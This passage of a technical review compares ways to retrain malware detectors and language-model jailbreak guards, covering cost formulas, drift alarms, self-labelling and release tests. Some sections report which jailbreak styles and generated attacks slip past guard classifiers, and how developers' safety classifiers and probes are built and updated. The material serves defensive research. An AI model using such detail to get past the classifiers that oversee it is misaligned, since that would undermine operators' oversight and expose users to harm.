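When an operator retrains from scratch each time, a bad round leaves no trace in the next version. This advantage is small if the problem shows up at once, because an operator who continues from the old weights can go back to a saved copy. It is larger if someone discovers three rounds later that a batch was mislabelled. An operator who retrains from scratch removes that batch and trains once, while one who continues from the old weights has to go back to the version before the mistake and repeat every later round.

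### Why a fresh start is affordable at this size

A guard has a large c in the cost formula E × N × c because each example passes through more than a billion weights, but E and N are small. The pretrained base needs only 1.5 epochs, compared with 25 to 250 for the Android detectors that started from random weights. The training set has a little over 200,000 records, while Sophos trained on hundreds of millions of files. One training run takes 48 chip-hours, or about $150 at an assumed $3 an hour.

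Continuing from the old weights could shorten only the training step. If Sangfor achieved the 2.56-fold speed-up that Verwimp and colleagues measured on images, training would take 2.3 hours instead of 6, and the round would take about 12 hours instead of 16. Generating and checking data would still take most of the time.

Retraining from scratch will take longer as the training set grows. Each round adds roughly 2,400 records, and Sangfor completes about seven rounds a month, so the set would double in about a year and a run would take 12 hours. Ming and colleagues repeated all six rounds with other base models of up to eight billion parameters and found the same pattern of gains, with losses of up to 1.7 points on the public tests. If training time grows in proportion to model size, the largest of these would need about 28 hours per run on the same chips.

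### Does the comparison favour retraining?

AdaptiveGuard scored lower than SESG on all six threats, but the size of the gap depended on the cause. It trailed by 80 points on false territorial claims and 29 points on dangerous safety advice because these requests look like ordinary text. Its program for spotting unfamiliar prompts flagged none of them, so the guard never trained on them. The starting weights did not cause these two gaps. SESG relies on staff to confirm each threat, and an operator could give AdaptiveGuard the same examples by hand.

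On the other four threats, the program did flag prompts, and Ming and colleagues trained AdaptiveGuard on the whole generated batch to give it the best chance. It trailed SESG by 2.6 to 4.5 points on the three jailbreak styles and by 11.8 on gambling. Even here, the two methods differ in several ways, since SESG trains all the weights on all the accumulated data, while AdaptiveGuard trains a small correction on the new batch.

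Ming and colleagues' results support keeping the old data in every update. However, they did not test a warm start on SESG's full training set, so it is unclear whether the deployed weights would have been an equally good place to start.

Ming and colleagues also built three test sets from published attacks. AdaptiveGuard did better than SESG on one of them, a role-play attack, scoring 98.9 to SESG's 97.1. All three sets contain only harmful prompts, so a guard that blocked everything would score 100.

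### Cheaper retraining and the guard's own labels

Piet and colleagues tested several ways to make full retraining cheaper. Each week, they retrained their guard on all the data collected so far. In one version, people labelled all the new requests. In another, the previous week's guard labelled them, which avoided the cost of human labelling. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, both versions caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.8% for a guard trained once on the first month's data.

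They then tried a smaller model, TinyLlama, and a version that freezes the three-billion-parameter model and trains only a final classification layer. The table gives the share of jailbreaks caught at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Guard | Trained once | Retrained weekly, human labels | Retrained weekly, own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three billion parameters, all weights | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
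| TinyLlama, about a third of the size | 93.5% | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| Three billion parameters, final layer only | 96.4% | 99.9% | 95.6% |

Training only the guard's final layer on human labels worked as well as training the whole network, and it takes much less computing. Training the same guard on its own labels left it worse than not updating it. Updating only the final layer therefore depends on good labels, which often cost more than the computing.

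Training on less data did not work well either. When Piet and colleagues kept only the half of the data on which the guard was least certain, detection fell from 99.8% to 97.8%, about the same as never retraining. With the least certain tenth, it fell to 96.8%. One likely reason is that the guard's own labels are least reliable on those requests. But Ming and colleagues saw a similar effect with checked labels. When they trained only on examples the deployed guard found hard, F1 fell by about nine points on both threats they tested, and adding some easy examples restored it. Easy examples seem to stop a guard from overcorrecting, whether it is trained on its own labels or on checked ones.

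Two features of the data make these results look better than an operator should expect. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks were sampled from only 76 templates shared on one website, so many test prompts resemble earlier training prompts. The drift was also slow. A guard trained on its own labels cannot learn an attack that it does not recognise at all. When Piet and colleagues tested two kinds of computer-generated attack that were absent from the data, the weekly guard caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that drew harmful answers.

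Piet and colleagues warn that retraining on all the accumulated data could become too expensive over several years, but their ten months of data contained only about 23,500 requests, so they did not reach that point.

### What large developers publish

Developers of large language models run guards on far more traffic than either research team, but they publish little about retraining them. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is one of the more detailed accounts, and covers the classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

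When someone reports a new jailbreak, Anthropic can have language models write many variations of it and train a new classifier on them. Creating the classifier takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it takes one to two hours, but deploying it sometimes takes days. As at Sangfor, a faster training method would hardly shorten the whole process.

Anthropic tested the approach on about 16,000 prompts from people it had asked to attack earlier classifiers, splitting the prompts by date. Training on variations of the earlier half cut the success rate of attacks in the later half from 11% to 0.53%. A determined attacker would probably succeed more often, because both halves came from the same exercise and nobody in it was attacking the new classifier.

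The update also raised the share of questions that the classifier wrongly blocked in a set of difficult but harmless biology questions, from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic suggests adding more harmless advanced biology to the training data, a remedy that SESG builds into every round.

Anthropic explains in a later post that the first generation of these classifiers learned from artificial examples, which language models wrote to match a list of rules about what to allow and what to block. A developer who has deleted customers' requests can therefore still generate new examples of every old category from the rules, and can add a category by adding a rule. Artificial examples may miss the odd ways real people write.

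More recent announcements describe how a classifier's behaviour changed but not how it was trained. In July 2026, Anthropic brought back its language model Fable 5 with an improved safety classifier after Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Anthropic wrote that its cybersecurity classifiers might change further with feedback, and that it can widen or narrow their "safety margin", a band of mostly harmless requests that they block as a precaution. If Anthropic does this by moving the score at which a classifier blocks a request, no training is needed. Updates can also aim to block fewer requests. For example, Anthropic plans to improve its biology classifiers so that more researchers can use the model. None of these accounts includes the number of epochs, the starting weights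 or the mix of old and new data.

The design of the newer classifiers partly determines how they are updated. The first generation added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the language model. In the second, a linear probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier, and the two together add about 1%. A linear probe is a weighted sum of numbers that the language model already computes while it answers. If a developer trains the probe with an ordinary convex loss, the starting weights hardly affect the result, as with logistic regression, and training from scratch takes little compute. But the numbers it sums mean something different in every language model, so a new release makes the old probe useless, much as a new feature list does to a malware detector. The developer then has to train another probe even if no attack has changed.

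## When should an update be made, and how is it checked before release?

An update is worth making when the errors it prevents would have cost more than the retraining, labels and tests. This is hard to judge because the operator has to forecast errors on files that do not exist yet. Checking a finished update is easier, as long as the test compares the old and new versions file by file as well as on average.

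### Weighing retraining against errors

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, turned the timing question into a formula. Time runs in periods, such as months, and in each period the operator either retrains or keeps the current model. The total cost is

cost = e × N × [α × R + sum of the error rates over all periods], where α = c / (e × N)

R is the number of retrains, c is the cost of one retrain, N is the number of items the model classifies per period, and e is the cost of one error. A retrain can mean fine-tuning the model or training a new one from scratch, and c includes computing, staff time and the risk of a bad release. The error rate in each period is that of the most recently trained model. α is the cost of one retrain relative to the cost of misclassifying every item in one period.

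In this invented example, a vendor's detector classifies 100,000 files a month, each error costs $1 and a retrain costs $3,000, so α is 0.03. A newly trained detector gets 2% of files wrong in its first month, and its error rate rises by one percentage point each month after that. The vendor last retrained a month ago, so without an update the error rate starts at 3%. The table shows the best six-month schedule for several numbers of retrains.

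| Retrains | Months of retraining | Errors | Cost of errors | Cost of retraining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 33,000 | $33,000 | $0 | $33,000 |
| 1 | 3 | 21,000 | $21,000 | $3,000 | $24,000 |
| 2 | 3 and 5 | 17,000 | $17,000 | $6,000 | $23,000 |
| 3 | 2, 4 and 6 | 15,000 | $15,000 | $9,000 | $24,000 |
| 6 | every month | 12,000 | $12,000 | $18,000 | $30,000 |

Retraining twice is cheapest. Monthly retraining prevents 5,000 more errors, but the retraining itself costs $12,000 more. If an update cost only $500 and worked as well as a retrain, monthly updates would be best, at $15,000 in total.

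Regol and colleagues also proved a limit on the number of retrains in the best schedule. If training one period later changes the error rate in any period by at most L, then over T periods

best number of retrains ≤ T − √(α / L)

In the example, L is 0.01 and the limit is 6 − √3 ≈ 4.3, so the vendor should never retrain more than four times. If the limit falls below 1, retraining is not worthwhile at all, which would happen here at a price above $25,000 per retrain. The true cut-off is $12,000, because a single retrain can save no more than that. The limit therefore doesn't rule out any worthwhile retrain, but at prices between $12,000 and $25,000 it still allows one that costs more than it saves.

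A real vendor does not know the future error rates. To estimate them, Regol and colleagues recorded how a few past models each performed in every later period. They then fitted a simple regression that predicts a model's error rate from its training date, the test date, the gap between them and a measure of how much the data has shifted. Their method compares the total cost of retraining now with that of waiting. It uses the 95th percentile of each forecast, in case the outcome is worse than expected.

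The tests used seven data sets, including electricity prices, flight delays and wildlife photographs, but none from security. The method had the lowest cost on six of them, averaged over a range of values of α. On the electricity data with α at 0.1, it retrained 2.5 times on average, at a cost of 2.24 in units of e × N. A schedule chosen with perfect foresight would have retrained 5.6 times at a cost of 1.93, and never retraining would have cost about 2.7, so the method achieved roughly three fifths of the possible saving. With α at 0.9, it almost never retrained and nearly matched perfect foresight.

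On the same data, a standard drift detector called ADWIN triggered an average of one retrain at each price, because its decision doesn't depend on the price. At the higher price, its cost was 3.27, which was worse than never retraining.

Use in security would need care because the plain error rate counts every mistake equally, although a missed ransomware sample usually does far more harm than a false alarm. The forecast also relies on past decay continuing, but Android detectors' scores have sometimes dropped abruptly, as they did between 2016 and 2017 in the LAMDA tests.

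### Retraining on a schedule or on an alarm

Berruz Chungata and colleagues compared three policies on Android malware: never retraining, retraining at fixed intervals, and retraining only when a program detects drift. They ran 400 experiments with four types of classifier and 20 pairings of five large malware families. In each experiment, the classifier had to tell the two paired families apart. They sorted the first family's files by date and split them into batches of 50, with 30 for training and 20 for testing. The second family supplied the same 50 comparison files throughout.

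They tried three drift detectors, none of which needs labels:

- A one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around the typical files in a batch. It signals drift when the ratio of files outside the boundary to files inside it changes by more than a set amount.
- A clustering method groups the files in neighbouring batches and signals drift when the groups become noticeably better or worse separated.
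- A statistical test called maximum mean discrepancy checks whether two consecutive batches could come from the same source.

The table shows the results for a multilayer perceptron. The numbers of models are estimates based on the average of 92 batches per family.

| Policy | Mean accuracy | Fewer models than retraining on every batch | Models trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 82.5% | – | 1 |
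| Retrain on every batch | 96.7% | – | 92 |
| Retrain on alarm, one-class machine | 94.9% | 65% | about 32 |
| Retrain on alarm, clustering | 94.8% | 58% | about 39 |
| Retrain on alarm, statistical test | 93.8% | 69% | about 29 |

Compared with retraining on every batch, retraining only after an alarm avoided about two thirds of the training but lowered accuracy by two to three points. An operator should expect different numbers, because the set-up inflated the results of both policies. The researchers tuned each classifier on the test files of its own batch. They then used those same files to score retraining on every batch, which raised its measured accuracy. They also took the alarm settings from among those that had given the best results, whereas a vendor would have to choose them in advance. They trained each classifier on only 60 files, none of them harmless.

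A drift alarm indicates that the data has changed, which does not necessarily mean the detector is performing worse. Harmless software can change without causing errors, and malware can change without triggering the alarm.

### Adding a family at once and retraining later

Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón (2026), in *FARM*, built a classifier for Windows malware families that makes a quick adjustment when a new family appears and retrains only when enough examples have accumulated:

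1. **Encode.** A network turns the 1,830 features of each file into 32 numbers. Its training pulls files of the same family together and pushes different families apart.
2. **Flag.** A program finds the dense groups within each known family. If a new file is too far from the centre of the nearest group, the program puts it in a buffer.
3. **Adjust.** When ten files in the buffer form a dense group, the program stores their average as a new family. The network's weights stay the same, so this step needs no training.
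4. **Retrain.** After 100 files of the new family have accumulated, the network trains again on the original data plus those files.

The classifier was trained on eight families, and eight others were introduced one at a time. The average F1 on the new families was 0.85 after the quick adjustment and 0.94 after retraining. The table gives the recall for some of the new families.

| New family | Recall after the adjustment | Recall after retraining |
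|---|---|---|
| vobfus | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| onlinegames | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| hupigon | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| wannacry | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| virut | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Average of all eight | 0.78 | 0.89 |

More than half of the average gain in F1 came from vobfus. The program had flagged only 20% of vobfus files as unfamiliar, compared with 84% across all the new families. Vobfus often installs fareit and zbot, two families the network had already been trained on, and the network placed its files close to theirs. Any alarm based on unfamiliarity may miss new malware that resembles old malware.

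Waiting for more than ten files before making the quick adjustment would probably gain little. In a separate test where the classifier had to tell all eight new families apart, it was right 64.9% of the time with one labelled file per family, 74.5% with five, 76.8% with ten and 77.8% with twenty.

Recall on virut fell after retraining even though the average rose by 11 points. Recall on the eight original families may have fallen too, but Guldemir and colleagues did not measure forgetting.

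### When labels are scarcer than computing

The supply of labels limits how often an update is useful. An operator who gets 50 labels a month and updates weekly has only about 12 new labels for each update. The operator can rent more processors in minutes, but cannot hire and train analysts to label samples that fast. Automated analysis in isolated environments also has queues, according to *ADAPT*, and antivirus verdicts can take weeks or months to settle.

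One response is to get more out of each label. Amalapuram and colleagues start from Chen, Ding and Wagner's detector, which learned from fully labelled data, and show that it performs worse when most labels are missing. They measured how well it detected malware in later months by the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over time. When only 20% of the initial data had labels, the score fell from 0.795 to 0.613 on Windows files from 2019 and 2020, and from 0.879 to 0.780 on Android apps from 2019 to 2021.

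Their own method, SEED, pairs each unlabelled file with the labelled file whose internal representation in the network is most similar, and trains the network to give both the same output. It leaves out unlabelled files that have no close enough match. With the same 20% of labels, SEED scored 0.810 on the Windows files and 0.855 on the Android apps. Elastic weight consolidation, an older method, scored 0.930 on the Android apps with all the labels, so missing labels can still lower performance.

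SEED also chooses which new files analysts should label each month. It splits the labelling budget evenly between the files closest to known malware and those closest to known harmless software. When Amalapuram and colleagues instead chose the files that least resembled anything known, most were harmless, and the detector became biased and did worse on later months.

The other response is to let the detector label new files itself. The danger is self-poisoning, in which a detector labels a file wrongly, trains on the mistake and becomes more confident in it. *ADAPT* accepts the detector's own label only above a confidence threshold, with separate thresholds for malware and harmless files. Drift lowers the detector's confidence on malware more than on harmless files, so a single strict threshold would let in few new malware samples. Each month, the threshold for a class moves towards the detector's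 average confidence on that class:

new threshold = λ × average confidence + (1 − λ) × base threshold

If the base threshold for malware is 0.9, the average confidence is 0.7 and λ is 0.5, the new threshold is 0.8. The method also trains the classifier on blends of two files with blended labels to make the confidence figures more reliable.

The table compares detectors that were never updated, those updated monthly on their own labels with this method, and those updated monthly on true labels. All figures are percentages.

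| Test data and detector | F1, never updated | F1, own labels | F1, true labels | False positive rate, never updated → own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android, 2020–2021, XGBoost | 44.9 | 57.1 | 68.3 | 0.66 → 0.24 |
| Android, 2013–2018, neural network | 57.0 | 76.8 | 89.0 | 1.67 → 0.81 |
| Android, 2013–2018, XGBoost | 66.5 | 73.2 | 85.5 | 0.97 → 2.26 |
| Windows, 2018, XGBoost | 92.3 | 93.5 | 93.1 | 3.58 → 4.45 |

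On the Android data, the detectors' own labels produced between a third and three fifths of the improvement that true labels did. On the Windows data, where drift was mild, the detectors' own labels worked slightly better than true labels, probably because only the self-labelled version used the blended files and other artificial variations.

In two of the four rows, F1 rose along with the false positive rate. An operator who limits that rate to 1% could not release the third detector as it stands. Raising its threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the detector would then miss some of the malware it had newly detected.

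F1 can hide even a complete failure. An older self-training method, Adaptive Random Forest, had an F1 of 69.7% on the same Windows files while flagging 91.8% of the harmless ones. Flagging every file would have given an F1 of about 69%.

### Counting the threats that a new version misses

Suppose a vendor tests an update on 10,000 old malware files. The old version catches 9,500 and the new one catches 9,600, so the update looks like an improvement. But comparing the verdicts file by file could give this result:

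| | New version catches | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version caught** | 9,300 | 200 |
| **Old version missed** | 300 | 200 |

The 200 files in the top right are regressions. Customers who were protected against them last week no longer are.

Ghiani and colleagues measure this with the negative flip rate, the share of files that the old version classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. Here it is 200 / 10,000 = 2%. The positive flip rate is the share that changed from wrong to right, which is 3%. If the old version was the best so far, the standard measure of forgetting is simply the difference:

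forgetting = negative flip rate − positive flip rate = 2% − 3% = −1%

Forgetting is negative, so by that measure the update did no harm. But an update that misclassified 1,000 files the old model got right, and corrected 1,100 it got wrong, would get the same score.

To reduce regressions, Ghiani and colleagues added a distillation penalty that gives 1.5 times the weight to files the old version classified correctly. The table gives results for their Android updates, made every three months and tested on past and current apps. The regression figures are negative flip rates on malware, and all figures are averages over the updates.

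| Update | 2017–2019 apps: recall | Regressions | 2014–2018 apps: recall | Regressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 84.0% | 3.17% | 84.9% | 2.92% |
| Replay of 200 old apps | 83.2% | 2.76% | 85.7% | 2.28% |
| New data only, with the penalty | 83.7% | 1.05% | 81.3% | 1.75% |
| Replay and the penalty | 81.9% | 1.00% | 81.4% | 1.33% |
| All old and new data | 87.1% | 1.16% | 92.3% | 0.54% |

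A penalty that holds a detector to its old verdicts makes it slower to learn new threats. On the 2017–2019 apps, the penalty cut regressions by two thirds with almost no loss of recall. On the 2014–2018 apps, the trade-off was poor. For every 10,000 malware files, the penalty prevented 117 regressions, but the detector missed 359 more files in total. The loss was greater on current and future apps, where recall fell from 70.8% to 61.9%.

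For harmless apps, regressions are new false alarms, which were much rarer. On the 2017–2019 apps, the rate per update was 0.48% with new data only and 0.13% with the penalty.

Training on all the old and new data, without any penalty, gave the highest recall on both collections and caused few regressions. But at each update, about one in 90 malware files in the 2017–2019 apps went from caught to missed, so an operator who keeps all the data still needs to count regressions.

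The penalty worked better for naming malware families, where adding it to synaptic intelligence raised average accuracy from 72.5% to 78.1% and lowered regressions from 9.8% to 7.4%.

### What two summary scores leave out

Researchers often reduce a whole sequence of updates to one or two numbers. Area under time (AUT) summarises a detector's performance over successive test periods. For N periods with scores f(1) to f(N), it is

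AUT = [1 / (N − 1)] × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)] / 2, for k from 1 to N − 1

AUT can be computed from any score with a maximum of 1. He et al. use F1, while Amalapuram et al. use the area under the precision-recall curve, so the two papers' AUT figures are not comparable.

Suppose a detector's F1 over six months is 0.95, 0.95, 0.50, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.95. The averages of neighbouring months are 0.95, 0.725, 0.725, 0.95 and 0.95, and the AUT is their mean, 0.86. A detector that scored 0.86 every month would have the same AUT, even though its detection never collapsed. AUT also gives the first and last months half the weight of the others, although the latest month matters most for a release decision. If the collapse came in the sixth month instead of the third, AUT would rise to 0.905.

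AUT on new data also does not measure forgetting. Applying the formula to He and colleagues' yearly scores on new apps gives 0.949 for fine-tuning on new data alone and 0.943 for joint training. On old apps, however, fine-tuning ended with an F1 of 0.656, against 0.943 for joint training.

Past-task retention (PTR), which He and colleagues used to measure forgetting, covers the old data. It is the detector's current score divided by its best score, averaged over the earlier periods. Suppose a detector's best F1 was 0.95 on each of the 2015, 2016 and 2017 test sets, and it now scores 0.57, 0.76 and 0.95. The ratios are 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so its PTR is 0.8.

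A PTR of 0.8 could mean an even loss of a fifth on every year or a large loss on one year, and these would call for different remedies. PTR compares a detector only with its own past, so a detector that never scored above 0.50 on any year and still scores 0.50 has a perfect PTR of 1. So does a detector that nobody has updated. Neither AUT nor PTR counts regressions, because both are calculated from scores for whole test sets.

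### What a release test should hold fixed

A release test needs limits that a good average cannot override. The results above suggest four:

- **The same false positive rate for both versions.** The operator sets each version's threshold to give the same rate on recent harmless files, such as 0.1%, and only then compares how much malware they catch. A separate set of harmless files should confirm the rate, because a threshold always fits the files that someone used to choose it.
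- **A minimum recall for every important family.** Virut's fall in the FARM test would show up here and nowhere in the average.
- **A minimum score for the worst month.** The operator scores each month of stored data separately and looks at the lowest figure.
- **A maximum number of regressions.** Someone should also look at which files they are, since 200 files from an extinct family matter less than 20 from an active one.

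Checking a model against these limits requires large test sets. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, a set of 10,000 harmless files produces about ten false alarms, and chance alone typically moves that number by about three in either direction, so the operator could not reliably tell a rate of 0.1% from 0.13%. A million files would produce about 1,000 false alarms, give or take 32. For families with few test files, a list of the missed files is more useful than a percentage, because with 20 files one extra miss lowers recall by five points.

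Each version's score on each family and month should also be compared with the best so far, which prevents the gradual decline that SESG's release rule allows.

In the invented case, the new version caught 100 more files overall. Suppose 150 of its 200 regressions came from one family of 400 files, of which the old version caught 380. Unless the update also gained files in that family, recall on it has dropped from 95% to 57.5%, and the update fails the test. The vendor could add more files from that family to the replayed data and train for a few more epochs, or add signatures for the 200 files as a stopgap. Running both versions and raising an alarm when either one does would keep every old detection, but if each has a false positive rate of 0.1%, the combined rate could reach 0.2%.
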